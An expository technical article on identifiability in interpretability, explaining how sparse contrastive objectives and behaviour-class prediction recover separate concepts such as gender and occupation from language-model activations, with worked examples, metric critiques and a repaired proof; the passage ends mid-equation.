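# Recovering Separate Concepts from Neural Network Activations with Sparse Contrastive Objectives

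## What does it mean to recover concepts along separate axes?

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a vector that the next layer takes as its input. In a language model, each vector is often a few thousand numbers long. These vectors are the network's *activations*, written g(x) for an input x. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, want to translate activations into terms that people use, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether the person it describes is a woman. An underlying factor of this kind is a *concept*, and the vector z = (z₁, …, z_d) collects the values of all d concepts for one input.

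Sparse contrastive objectives are training losses for making that translation without concept labels. A loss, or objective, is the quantity that a model is trained to minimise. These losses are contrastive because they compare inputs with one another, and sparse because their designers assume that the compared inputs differ in only a few concepts.

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) built one such objective for language models in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. In their running example, a model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. They suppose that the model tends to answer yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers, while for accountants and lecturers it is more likely to answer yes if the biography is a man's. Two concepts, occupation and gender, then account for the answers. Someone auditing the model for bias would like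 one number for each concept. The activations contain this information, but usually no single entry encodes only gender.

### Concepts as directions

Most attempts to recover concepts from activations start from the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) states it as an equation that amounts to g(x) = Az, where g(x) is the activation vector for input x, z lists the concept values, and A is a fixed matrix. Column j of A is the direction of concept j, so raising z_j by one unit adds that column to the activations, whatever else the input contains.

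There is decent evidence for this, though some of it is thin. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the first two was close to the activations for the third. Across ten further examples, the match beat a calibrated baseline for activations but not for raw pixels, so the additivity comes from the network. However, ten examples is a small sample, and two objects side by side are an easy case. For text, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Each probe detected its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. The researchers first had to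 split concepts with several values, such as domain, into separate yes-or-no concepts, because a many-valued concept may not fit on one line.

The hypothesis gives every concept a direction, which need not coincide with a coordinate. Coordinate k of the activations is a sum of all the concepts weighted by row k of A, and in general many of those weights are nonzero. This doesn't limit the network's computation, since a later layer's weight matrix can pick out an oblique direction as easily as a coordinate. A language model may also represent far more concepts than its activations have coordinates, in which case the directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. In either case, the individual coordinates end up *polysemantic*, meaning that each typically represents a combination of human-interpretable features (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised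 Concept Extraction*).

### Two grades of recovery

To undo the mixing, one trains an encoder, a function that computes a new vector, the *code* ẑ, from the activations. A code is *axis-aligned* if each of its coordinates varies with exactly one concept, and *entangled* if some coordinate mixes several.

We can't expect to recover concepts exactly (ẑ = z) without labels, because no data could determine whether gender should be the first coordinate or the second, or whether occupation should run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022), which studies image networks, therefore aims for ẑ = PSz, where the permutation matrix P reorders the concepts and the diagonal matrix S, with no zeros on its diagonal, rescales them. These two ambiguities are acceptable because neither mixes one concept with another.

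A method is *identifiable* up to some class of transformations if every code that minimises its objective equals the true concepts up to a transformation in that class. The word "every" matters. A lucky training run may produce an axis-aligned code under almost any objective; identifiability means that no equally good solution looks otherwise. The theory of sparse contrastive objectives turns on two grades:

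- *Linear identifiability*: every optimal code has the form ẑ = Lz for some invertible matrix L, sometimes with a constant added. All the information about the concepts survives, but L may mix them.
- *Identifiability up to permutation and scaling*: every optimal code has the form ẑ = PSz. This is the formal meaning of guaranteed axis alignment.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) lists a further class, in which each coordinate is a smooth invertible function of one concept. The scale of each concept may be stretched unevenly, but the concepts remain on separate coordinates.

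The weaker grade is enough for some uses but not others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that it is enough for yes-or-no classification, since a linear map leaves linearly separable groups separable. Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does, may need only that a group of related concepts stays together in its own subspace. Editing a particular item of knowledge needs the individual coordinate. The bias audit above does too, because if a coordinate blends gender with occupation, changing it changes both, and auditors cannot attribute the altered answer to either one.

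### A rotation by 45 degrees

Take two independent concepts, z₁ and z₂, each with mean zero and variance one. The first code simply copies them. The second has coordinates

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which is the first code turned by 45 degrees. Nothing has gone missing, because z₁ = (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2. Yet neither new coordinate stands for a concept. One is a sum and the other a difference, and each leans on both concepts equally.

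The covariance of ẑ₁ with z₁ is 1/√2, and both have variance one, so their correlation is also 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three pairings have the same correlation, except that one is negative. When researchers know the true concepts, they score a code by its *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). They match each concept with a code coordinate and average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. The copied code scores 1, and the rotated code scores about 0.71 under any matching.

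With two concepts, a score of 0.71 out of 1 can mean complete mixing, though readers will probably take it for partial success. For a rotation by an angle θ, the score is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. This is smallest at 45 degrees, where it is about 0.71, so no rotation of the pair can score lower. A code that is off by 20 degrees still scores 0.94. The score for complete mixing also depends on the number of concepts. An orthogonal code that blends four of them in equal parts scores 0.5.

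The *DCI scores* separate what MCC runs together. They start from a table of importances, R, in which the entry R_ij measures how much coordinate i contributes to predicting concept j. In practice the importances come from trained classifiers. *Disentanglement* measures how far each coordinate concentrates on one concept. With the importances of coordinate i scaled to sum to one, Mueller and colleagues give it as

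D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij,

which is one minus the entropy of the row. *Completeness* applies the same formula down each column, and so measures how far each concept sits in a single coordinate. *Informativeness* is one minus the error of a classifier that predicts the concepts from the whole code.

In the rotated code, every importance is one half. With base-two logarithms, D_i = 1 + 2 × ½ × (−1) = 0, and the same calculation gives a completeness of 0. Informativeness is 1 because a linear classifier can undo the rotation. For the code that is off by 20 degrees, using squared correlations as importances gives a disentanglement of about 0.48, compared with an MCC of 0.94. A small tilt therefore lowers the DCI disentanglement score much more than it lowers MCC.

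Training does produce codes like this. In a synthetic test with two concepts, a baseline from Goyal and colleagues, trained to reconstruct its input and predict behaviour without a contrastive term, scored 0.72 on MCC, 0 on both disentanglement and completeness, and 1 on informativeness. These scores are nearly the same as those of the 45-degree rotation.

A code can also have high disentanglement but low completeness, as when it spreads gender over ten coordinates, each sensitive to gender alone. Mueller and colleagues add a fourth score, *explicitness*, which measures how simple a classifier can be and still predict the concepts from the code, and they match the scores to the grades of recovery. Full informativeness and explicitness indicate recovery up to a linear map. Each concept has its own coordinate only when disentanglement and completeness are also full. A common alternative, the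 R² of a linear regression from code to concepts, is 1 for both codes in the example, and *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) accordingly classes it as a measure of predictability, not identifiability.

The figure of 0.71 assumes that the two concepts are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the sum coordinate correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.95 when ρ = 0.8, even though the code is exactly as entangled as before. The MCC then depends on how coordinates are matched to concepts. Mueller and colleagues take the most correlated coordinate for each concept, which here would be the sum both times, for a score of 0.95. Joshi and colleagues, in the study of metrics, require a different coordinate for each concept, so one concept is matched to the difference, at 0.32, and the average drops to 0.63. Entangled codes can still score high under this stricter rule.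 For randomly drawn linear mixes, Joshi and colleagues prove that the one-to-one score approaches 1 as the concepts become perfectly correlated, and in their simulations entangled codes reached 0.97.

Small samples also inflate MCC. A code of random noise scored 0.83 when there were as many coordinates as concepts and twice as many samples.

### Why the data alone cannot choose

Usually, nobody knows the true concepts, and a learner has only the activations. Could it still choose the copied code over the rotated one?

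If the two concepts are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, no method can distinguish them from a rotated pair using the activations alone. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation doesn't change, so the rotated pair is also two independent standard Gaussians. The activations can be written as Az, where z contains the two concepts, or as a different matrix applied to the rotated concepts, and both predict exactly the same data.

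Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is not limited to Gaussian concepts. For any two or more independent concepts z with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every concept almost everywhere. Rotating two uniform concepts directly would tilt the square of their possible values, but one can transform each concept into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform the results back to uniform. A method that finds the right code when z is the truth therefore finds an entangled code when f(z) is the truth, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the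 problem of unmixing independent signals after an unknown nonlinear distortion. The theorem holds even with infinitely many samples, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

Locatello and colleagues also support the theorem with experiments in the same work. They trained more than 12,000 models using six unsupervised methods and seven image data sets. Random seeds and settings such as the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

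The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, so recovering the concepts may still be possible under stronger assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis is a large assumption of this kind, since it rules out all the nonlinear stretching. Two classical results then apply, and Leemann and colleagues carry both over to concept extraction. Principal component analysis finds the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis works for any invertible matrix, provided the concepts are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. In the two-concept example, the copied code can therefore be singled out if the concepts are uniform, but not if they are Gaussian.

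This helps little with language models, because the second result requires the concepts to be independent. Occupation and gender, for example, correlate in real biographies, as do height and weight, or wing colour and head colour in birds. Neither result covers a network with more concepts than coordinates.

### What sparse autoencoders settle, and what they leave open

The most widely used response in language-model interpretability adds a different assumption, that any one input involves few concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) consists of an encoder φ, which computes a code from an activation vector a, and a decoder ψ, which tries to rebuild a from the code. The code usually has many more coordinates than the activations. Training minimises

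E‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁,

where the first term is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and the second adds up the absolute sizes of the code's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) traces the design to two premises, the linear representation hypothesis and superposition: if concepts add up linearly in a cramped space, and few are active at a time, a large sparse code might pull them apart.

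The reconstruction term does not determine the axes. If an autoencoder's code is rotated and its decoder first reverses the rotation, the output and error stay the same. Only the penalty can favor particular axes, and its effect depends on the data. If only one of the two concepts is non-zero in each input, the rotated code spreads that value over two coordinates and its penalty is √2 times as large, so the axis-aligned code has the lower loss. If both concepts vary in every input and are Gaussian, the expected penalty is about 1.6λ for either code, so the loss does not favor either one. Gender and occupation look more like the second case, as nearly every biography has both.

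The penalty can also favour a code that is sparser than the true one. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of unit length and often occur together, each at strength one. Representing them with separate coordinates incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single coordinate for the combination, with a unit direction halfway between, reconstructs the same activations with a penalty of 1.41λ. An SAE with spare coordinates may therefore lower its loss by giving the pair its own coordinate. An SAE can also split one concept across several coordinates. Goyal and colleagues cite a case in which an SAE could break "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each piece makes sense to a reader, but no single coordinate then controls the concept.

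In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues discuss a case study of the resulting error of inference, which they call *proxy gaming*. A team trains an SAE, finds that it reconstructs activations accurately with a sparse code, obtains good scores for automatically generated descriptions of its features, and reports that it has discovered the model's concepts. This amounts to claiming that the code equals the concepts up to permutation and scaling, but the team has only shown that the code does well on the loss above. Several different sparse codes can reach similar values of that loss, and the same SAE trained from another random seed can indeed yield different features. Good description scores don't prove the claim either, since even random structure can score highly. A given SAE may still have found concepts, but its loss can't prove that it has.

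### What a comparison adds

According to the position paper, the gap would close under conditions on the data that allow only one optimal code, up to order and units. Pairs of inputs offer one way to get such conditions. In their work on sparse shift autoencoders, Joshi and colleagues compare the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves a judgement, a colour, a shape, a texture and an object, but only the judgement, colour and texture differ between them. The difference between two descriptions can therefore be sparse even when each description involves many concepts.

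In the two-concept example, if two inputs agree on z₂ and differ by δ in z₁, the difference between their codes, called the *shift*, is (δ, 0) in the copied code and (δ/√2, −δ/√2) in the rotated one. The shift therefore has one non-zero entry in the copied code and two in the rotated one. This count doesn't depend on how the concepts are distributed, so it distinguishes the codes even for Gaussians, which no amount of unpaired data could do. The learner also doesn't need a label saying that the concept that changed was gender. It does need suitable pairs, because if gender and occupation always changed together in the same proportion, the learner would recover a blend of the two.

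## How does the sparse contrastive objective work?

Real biographies don't come in pairs that differ only in gender or only in occupation, so Goyal and colleagues search for suitable pairs during training and use the language model's behaviour to narrow the search. If two biographies lead the model to behave differently, at least one of the concepts behind its behaviour must differ between them. The method assumes that for some of these pairs, exactly one concept differs.

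### Sorting outputs into behaviour classes

The procedure starts from a set of inputs x and the model's responses to them. Each input gets a label c for its *behaviour class*, a group of inputs to which the model responds in the same coarse way. A domain expert can define the classes, or a clustering algorithm can group the probabilities that the model gives to its next token. In the income example, the probability of "yes" falls into four ranges, which give four classes:

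- *high*: people in high-income occupations, of either gender
- *medium men*: men in medium-income occupations
- *medium women*: women in medium-income occupations
- *low*: people in low-income occupations, of either gender

The example is idealised. For their experiment, Goyal and colleagues took real biographies, sorted the occupations into three levels by median male salary, and simulated the behaviour from the gender and occupation labels. The four classes therefore hold by construction, regardless of how a real model would have answered.

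Goyal and colleagues assume that a simple rule, the *high-level model* M, relates the concepts z to the class c. Once we know z, nothing else in the biography affects the class. This idea comes from the theory of causal abstraction. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a high-level model is a faithful proxy for a neural network if the causal effects of its components summarise the causal effects inside the network. Earlier researchers wrote out the whole high-level model and used it as supervision for finding concepts in activations, whereas Goyal and colleagues only assume that a suitable one exists.

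*Towards Disentangled High-level Causal Explanations in Text*, an earlier paper that Drouin co-wrote, gives a reason for working with activations rather than words. Different tokens can express the same factor, and an effective intervention has to change all of them together. For example, a biography may convey gender through a first name, several pronouns and a mention of a husband.

### The one concept that separates two classes

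An *interchange intervention* on concept r replaces the r-th concept value of one input, x_i, with that of another, x_j. The other concepts of x_i keep their values, and the high-level model assigns a class to the result. Interpretability researchers also use the term for copying activations from one run of a network into another. Here the intervention applies only to the high-level model, and training never intervenes on the language model. Because the high-level model is unknown, the intervention serves to state an assumption.

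Concept r is the *causal differentiating concept* between classes k and l if it meets two conditions:

- *Necessary*: for every input in class k and every input in class l, swapping in any single concept other than r fails to move the first input into class l.
- *Sufficient*: for at least one such pair of inputs, swapping in concept r does move it there.

Gender is the differentiating concept between medium men and medium women, since they all have medium-income occupations and swapping those occupations would not move anyone to the other group. Occupation is the differentiating concept between the high and low groups. Comparing the high group with medium men shows why sufficiency has to hold only for some pairs. A male lawyer given a male accountant's occupation joins the medium men, but a female lawyer given the same occupation joins the medium women unless her gender is also changed.

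For some behaviours, no concept differentiates the two classes. Suppose a model answered yes for men in high-income occupations and no for everyone else. Changing only a female lawyer's gender would turn the no into a yes, as would changing only a male painter's occupation. Neither change is needed in every case, so neither concept differentiates the classes, although both affect the answer.

Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept is the differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes. The income example meets this assumption, but only just in the case of gender: of the six pairs of classes, five turn on occupation and one on gender. It follows that for each of these pairs there are inputs x_k and x_l with

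z_l = z_k + δ_kl,

where δ_kl is a *one-sparse shift*, a vector with a single non-zero entry at the position of the differentiating concept. This step takes for granted that the data contain an input with the swapped concept values.

### Predicting behaviour through a bottleneck

The encoder τ is a small feed-forward network on top of the language model's final layer. It turns the activations into a code ẑ = τ(g(x)) with only d coordinates, one for each concept that the researchers expect to find. A single linear layer then predicts the behaviour class from the code:

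p̂(c | x) = exp(q_c · ẑ) / Σ_j exp(q_j · ẑ),

where q_c is a learned weight vector for class c. The first part of the objective is the cross-entropy

L₁ = −Σ_i log p̂(c_i | x_i),

which is small when the predictor gives each input's actual class a high probability. (The version that Goyal and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS prints the sum without its minus sign, but the proof treats it as a cross-entropy.)

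The predictor has this form because Goyal and colleagues assume that the true probability of each class is also a softmax of linear functions of the concepts, which they call the *log-linear assumption*. The final layer of a language model affects next-token scores linearly, and they extend this from tokens to behaviours. They don't assume that the activations are linear in the concepts, and the encoder can be nonlinear.

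The bottleneck limits the code to two coordinates, so the encoder has to discard the many features of a biography that don't help predict the class, such as its length or the town it mentions. But the prediction loss L₁ can't determine the code's axes. If we multiply every code by an invertible matrix M, and every weight vector by the inverse transpose of M, the products q_c · ẑ stay the same and so does L₁. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under the log-linear assumption, L₁ recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a constant.

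### Matching pairs to a guessed shift

To fix the axes, Goyal and colleagues adapt a method developed for images in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022). In that paper's working example, an agent pushes balls around a scene, shifting their coordinates by an unknown amount, and the learner receives one picture from before each action and one from after. For each action, the learner guesses a one-sparse shift and trains the encoder so that the code of the second picture equals the code of the first plus the guess. The training data doesn't need labels for which coordinate the action changed or how far it moved.

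Biographies have no before and after, so the training must also find the pairs. For two classes k and l, the second part of the objective is

L₂ = min ‖τ(g(x_l)) − τ(g(x_k)) − δ̂_kl‖²,

where the minimum runs over sampled inputs x_k from class k and x_l from class l, and the guess δ̂_kl has one non-zero entry. Training adjusts both the encoder and the guesses to lower this distance. Goyal and colleagues describe the result as finding "pseudo" counterfactual pairs: biographies of different people that happen to differ in one relevant concept.

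For a single pair of inputs, the best one-sparse guess equals the difference between their codes on the coordinate where they differ most, and is zero on the others. The loss is the sum of the squared differences on those other coordinates. For example, suppose gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and occupation is 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high. A male accountant has concept values (1, 1) and a female accountant has (0, 1). If the code copies the concepts, the change from the man to the woman is (−1, 0), which a one-sparse guess matches exactly. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the change is (−0.71, 0.71), and the best one-sparse guess leaves a loss of 0.5.

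However, because L₂ counts only the best pair, entangled codes can often escape the penalty. A male accountant and a woman lawyer differ in both concepts, by (−1, 1), which the rotation turns into (0, 1.41). For the rotated code, this is a perfect one-sparse pair. The smallest loss that each code can reach is as follows:

| Classes compared | Differentiating concept | Copied code | Rotated code |
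|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium men | Occupation | 0 | 0 |
| High, medium women | Occupation | 0 | 0 |
| High, low | Occupation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium men, medium women | Gender | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium men, low | Occupation | 0 | 0 |
| Medium women, low | Occupation | 0 | 0 |

Only two of the six comparisons count against the rotated code. Medium men and medium women always have the same occupation level, so a change in occupation cannot offset the change in gender. High and low differ by two occupation levels, which a gender difference of one is too small to offset. For the general case, Goyal and colleagues state a theorem that minimising both losses recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling if their two assumptions hold.

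### Why the code does not collapse

L₂ alone has a useless solution. Ahuja and colleagues point out, for their version of the loss, that an encoder that maps every input to zero perfectly matches guesses that are all zero. The prediction loss rules this out because a predictor given the same code for every input must assign every input the same class probabilities. With four equally common classes, the cross-entropy then can't fall below log 4, or about 1.39 per input, while a code that separates the classes can bring it close to zero.

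L₂ alone also has no connection to the income question, because a code for the length and verb tense of a biography could yield one-coordinate pairs just as well. L₁ selects the concepts that matter for the model's behaviour, and L₂ then selects the axes among the codes that predict that behaviour.

Like Ahuja and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues require the guessed shifts to span all d dimensions, so each coordinate must be the one guessed to shift for at least one pair of classes. The income example shows why the prediction loss isn't enough. Its four classes have a natural order, from the most to the least likely to get a yes. A code could record that order in its first coordinate and keep its second constant. Any two classes would then differ in only one coordinate, so L₂ would be zero, and a linear predictor with constant terms could separate the four classes along a line. But this code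 would only restate the probability of "yes", and an auditor would learn nothing about gender from it. The span requirement excludes it because at least one pair of classes must shift along the second coordinate.

Neither requirement fixes the scale of the code. If the encoder's outputs and the guesses all shrink to a tenth of their size, L₂ falls by a factor of 100, and weights ten times as large restore the old predictions. This is harmless if L₂ can reach exactly zero, because shrinking can't lower it any further. But some mismatch will remain with real text, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the code without making it any less entangled.

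### How training finds the shift

In practice, Goyal and colleagues find the guess for each pair of classes by searching over the d coordinates. For each input from class k, they sample five partners from class l and keep the partner with the smallest distance.

This differs from the formula above, which takes the minimum over both inputs, because every input in class k now counts, including those with no suitable partner. For a woman lawyer, every partner among the medium men differs in both gender and occupation, so even the copied code has a loss of 1 for her. Suppose men and women are equally common in the high and low classes, all possible partners are available, and each pair of inputs gets its own best guess. Averaged over every pair of classes in both directions, the loss is 0.17 for the copied code and 0.25 for the rotated one. With the minimum over both inputs, the averages would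 be 0 and 0.17. The copied code, which is the correct one, still has the lower loss, but its advantage is half as large, and it no longer reaches the zero loss covered by the theorem.

Five sampled partners also become too few as the number of concepts grows. With ten independent yes-or-no concepts, each evenly split, a random partner agrees with an input on nine given concepts about once in 512 draws, so five partners would include such a match about 1% of the time. The experiments use two or three concepts, for which five partners are usually enough.

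The submitted version leaves out some details needed to reproduce the training from the text alone. It gives no weight for combining L₁ with L₂, and it doesn't explain how the search over coordinates enforces the span requirement. Goyal and colleagues' abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings describes the same constrained contrastive objective and makes the same claim for it.

### Contrastive without negatives

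In machine learning, "contrastive" usually suggests a loss such as *InfoNCE*, which trains an encoder to pick an input's true partner out of a set of random alternatives. For an input x with partner x⁺, it is

−log [exp s(x, x⁺) / Σ exp s(x, x′)],

where s measures the similarity of two codes and the sum runs over the partner and the alternatives. The partner is typically another view of the same thing, such as a second crop of one photograph. The loss pulls the two codes together and pushes the alternatives away, and this push prevents collapse: if all codes were equal, the encoder could only pick the partner by chance.

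L₂ has no random alternatives, and its two inputs come from different classes. It does not reward a small difference between their codes in itself. Only the direction of the difference matters, since a large change along the chosen coordinate adds nothing to the loss once the guess matches it. The prediction loss and the span requirement must therefore do what the alternatives do in InfoNCE.

### Where the sparsity applies

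A sparse autoencoder's L1 penalty applies to the code of each input, which works poorly for biographies because nearly all of them involve both concepts. Goyal and colleagues allow both coordinates to be active in every input and restrict only the difference between two inputs' codes.

The restriction also differs from an L1 penalty, which shrinks large values and trades sparsity against the rest of the loss. The guess δ̂_kl always has exactly one non-zero entry, which can be any size. The squared distance penalizes deviations from the guess but does not rule them out. No setting allows a guess with two non-zero entries, so the objective cannot represent a case where two concepts must change together to get from one class to another.

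Researchers have tried sparsity in several other places, and Goyal and colleagues list most of them:

- *In the decoding from concepts to observations.* Each observed variable depends on only a few concepts, as if some entries of the activations reflected gender alone.
- *In changes over time.* Each concept depends on only a few of the concepts or actions a moment earlier, which suits video better than separate biographies.
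- *In the link from concepts to labels.* Each of many prediction tasks uses only a few concepts, so that predicting salary might need occupation while predicting a pronoun needs gender.
- *In the difference between paired inputs.* Ahuja and colleagues start from pairs with a known before and after. Sparse shift autoencoders also use pairs, but allow an unknown number of concepts to change, as Joshi and colleagues explain in their position paper.

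The income method is most similar to the last of these. Goyal and colleagues add the use of behaviour classes to look for sparse pairs in unpaired data.

### What supervision remains

Goyal and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no concept labels, contrasting pairs of prompts or complete high-level model. It does need behaviour classes, and the choice of classes can determine what it is able to find. Suppose a clustering algorithm merged the medium men with the high class because both have a fairly high probability of "yes". A male accountant in the merged class would then move to the medium women through a change of gender, and a woman lawyer through a change of occupation. No single concept would be necessary for that move. Gender would no longer differentiate any pair of classes, so an auditor using these three clusters would lose the guarantee for gender, the concept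 under audit.

Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts, d. In the income example, they know it is two. In a case study of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, Goyal and colleagues used common phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot" to compute probabilities of refusal, clustered these into three classes, and set d to two. Researchers choose the phrases, the number of classes and the number of concepts. They also have to name each coordinate, because the objective returns numbers without labels.

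Goyal and colleagues also used concept labels to choose settings. For the biographies, they selected the depth and width of the bottleneck by the disentanglement score on validation data, which requires the true genders and occupations. This is substantial help, since Locatello and colleagues found that settings and random seeds matter more than the choice of method. The refusal study has no true concepts to score against, so Goyal and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best on the biographies.

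## Why does predicting behaviour fix the concepts only up to a linear map?

The concepts enter the prediction loss L₁ only through the probabilities of the behaviour classes. Under the log-linear assumption, the ratios of those probabilities determine weighted sums of the concepts, whose weights are unknown. A code that predicts the classes perfectly must yield the same sums. If there are enough of these sums, the code must be a linear function of the concepts, and L₁ is the same for every invertible linear function.

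### From equal probabilities to a linear code

Goyal and colleagues assume that the true probability of class c is

p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z),

where w_c is an unknown weight vector. The predictor has the same form, with ẑ and q_c in place of z and w_c. Its average cross-entropy is the entropy of the true probabilities, which training can't change, plus a gap (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) that is zero only if the predicted and true probabilities agree. Suppose that some encoder and predictor can close this gap for every input. This requires the activations to contain the relevant information and the encoder to be flexible enough to extract it. Every minimiser of L₁ then predicts the true probabilities exactly.

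Let N be the sum in the denominator above, and N̂ the corresponding sum for the predictor. Setting the two probabilities equal and taking logarithms gives, for every class c,

q_c · ẑ = w_c · z + b, where b = log N̂ − log N.

The term b is the same for all classes but differs from input to input, because both sums depend on the input. To remove it, choose class 1 as a reference and subtract its equation from the others:

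(q_c − q_1) · ẑ = (w_c − w_1) · z.

The right-hand side is the logarithm of p(c | z) / p(1 | z), so each equation sets a weighted sum of code coordinates equal to a weighted sum of concepts.

Now suppose that d of the differences w_c − w_1 are linearly independent. Stack them as the rows of a d × d matrix W, and stack the matching learned differences as the rows of Q, so that Qẑ = Wz. W is invertible by assumption. Q is invertible too, as long as the concept vectors in the data span all d dimensions. If some combination of Q's rows were zero, the same combination of W's rows would give zero for every z in the data, and would itself have to be zero, which contradicts their independence. Therefore

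ẑ = Q⁻¹W z,

which is linear identifiability with L = Q⁻¹W. If the classes also have constant terms, as in most linear layers, the same steps add a constant to the right-hand side, provided that the concept vectors don't all lie in one plane or line of lower dimension.

Getting d independent differences takes at least d + 1 classes, but having that many doesn't guarantee them. For example, four classes with weight vectors (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are more than the three needed for two concepts, but all their differences are multiples of (1, 1), so the class probabilities determine only z₁ + z₂.

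### The gap in the printed proof

In the version submitted to NeurIPS, Goyal and colleagues stack the equations without first subtracting a reference class, so b remains. They conclude that ẑ = Az + b′ whenever there are more than d classes, treating b′ as a constant. But b need not be constant. If the code is ẑ = z and the weights are q_c = w_c + v, with the same vector v for every class, then every class's score rises by v · z, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The predictor is therefore still perfect, but b equals v · z, which varies from one biography to the next.

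The argument as printed does not rule out an input-dependent term that might not be linear in the concepts. Such a term would also undermine the proof of axis alignment, which subtracts the codes of two inputs and requires b′ to cancel.

The subtraction above fixes the gap in the proof. It uses up one equation, so the proof needs one more class than there are concepts, as Goyal and colleagues already state. We need the repaired proof to show that b is linear in the concepts, since b = q_1 · Lz − w_1 · z follows only once we know that ẑ = Lz. The theorem therefore holds if the differences between the class weights span all d dimensions, a condition that its statement omits.

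### What the predictor absorbs

With L₁ alone, neither a better optimiser nor more data can narrow L down, because the predictor can undo any invertible L by using the weights (L⁻¹)ᵀw_c.

If three classes have weight vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input has concept values (1, 0), the class probabilities are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The log-ratios of the second and third probabilities to the first are 1 and 0, which happen to be the concept values. But a learner trained only to match the probabilities could equally well use a code rotated by 45 degrees. The input then has the code (0.71, −0.71), the weight vectors become (0, 0), (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and the scores are still 0, 1 and 0. The predictions are still perfect, but each coordinate of the rotated code mixes the two concepts equally.

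### Earlier forms of the argument

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, use the same cancellation to compare two trained networks. They take the ratio of two class probabilities, where the denominators cancel, and collect as many independent ratios as the code has coordinates. They conclude that if two networks with this softmax form assign the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns one network's code into the other's. The result covers image classifiers, language models such as GPT-2, and InfoNCE-style contrastive models.

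The true concepts don't appear in this theorem. Deriving the result for behaviour classes from it requires substituting the true high-level model for one of the networks, which the log-linear assumption allows. If that assumption is false, two training runs may still agree up to a linear map while both codes are nonlinear distortions of the concepts. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that either code recovers the concepts.

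Roeder and colleagues first tested their claim in a setting that met all its conditions, with 18 classes and a two-coordinate code. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map aligned the codes of two networks with different random starts almost perfectly. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The final layers, to which the theorem applies, were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers. This supports the claim only loosely, because the four models differ in width and don't assign identical probabilities.

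Goyal and colleagues credit the log-linear step to Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*. There, several prediction tasks share the same underlying concepts, and the log-odds of each task's label are a linear function of them. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the individual concepts, so Ahuja and colleagues also require the code's coordinates to be statistically independent. They prove that this recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling when there are as many tasks as concepts and the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian. In practice, they first train the predictor, which removes the nonlinear distortion, and then run linear independent component analysis on its code to undo the remaining linear mixing. This method can't be used for the biographies, because gender and occupation are correlated.

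*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that the code is again linear in the concepts when the concept vectors have length one, and so lie on a sphere. If the code also has length one, the linear map must be orthogonal. This rules out stretching and skewing but still allows a rotation by 45 degrees, which mixes the concepts. The proof also accounts for the vector that all class weights may share, the same freedom that makes b vary, and shows that this vector is zero if the weight vectors have length one as well.

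### When the code has the wrong size

These derivations assume that the code has the right number of coordinates. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out what happens when it doesn't. They define the *effective dimension* of a set of labels as the number of independent directions among the differences between class weights. This dimension may be smaller than the number of concepts if the labels ignore some concepts or always depend on the same combination of them.

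If the code has at least as many coordinates as the effective dimension, every optimal code has the form

ẑ = Az + ν(z),

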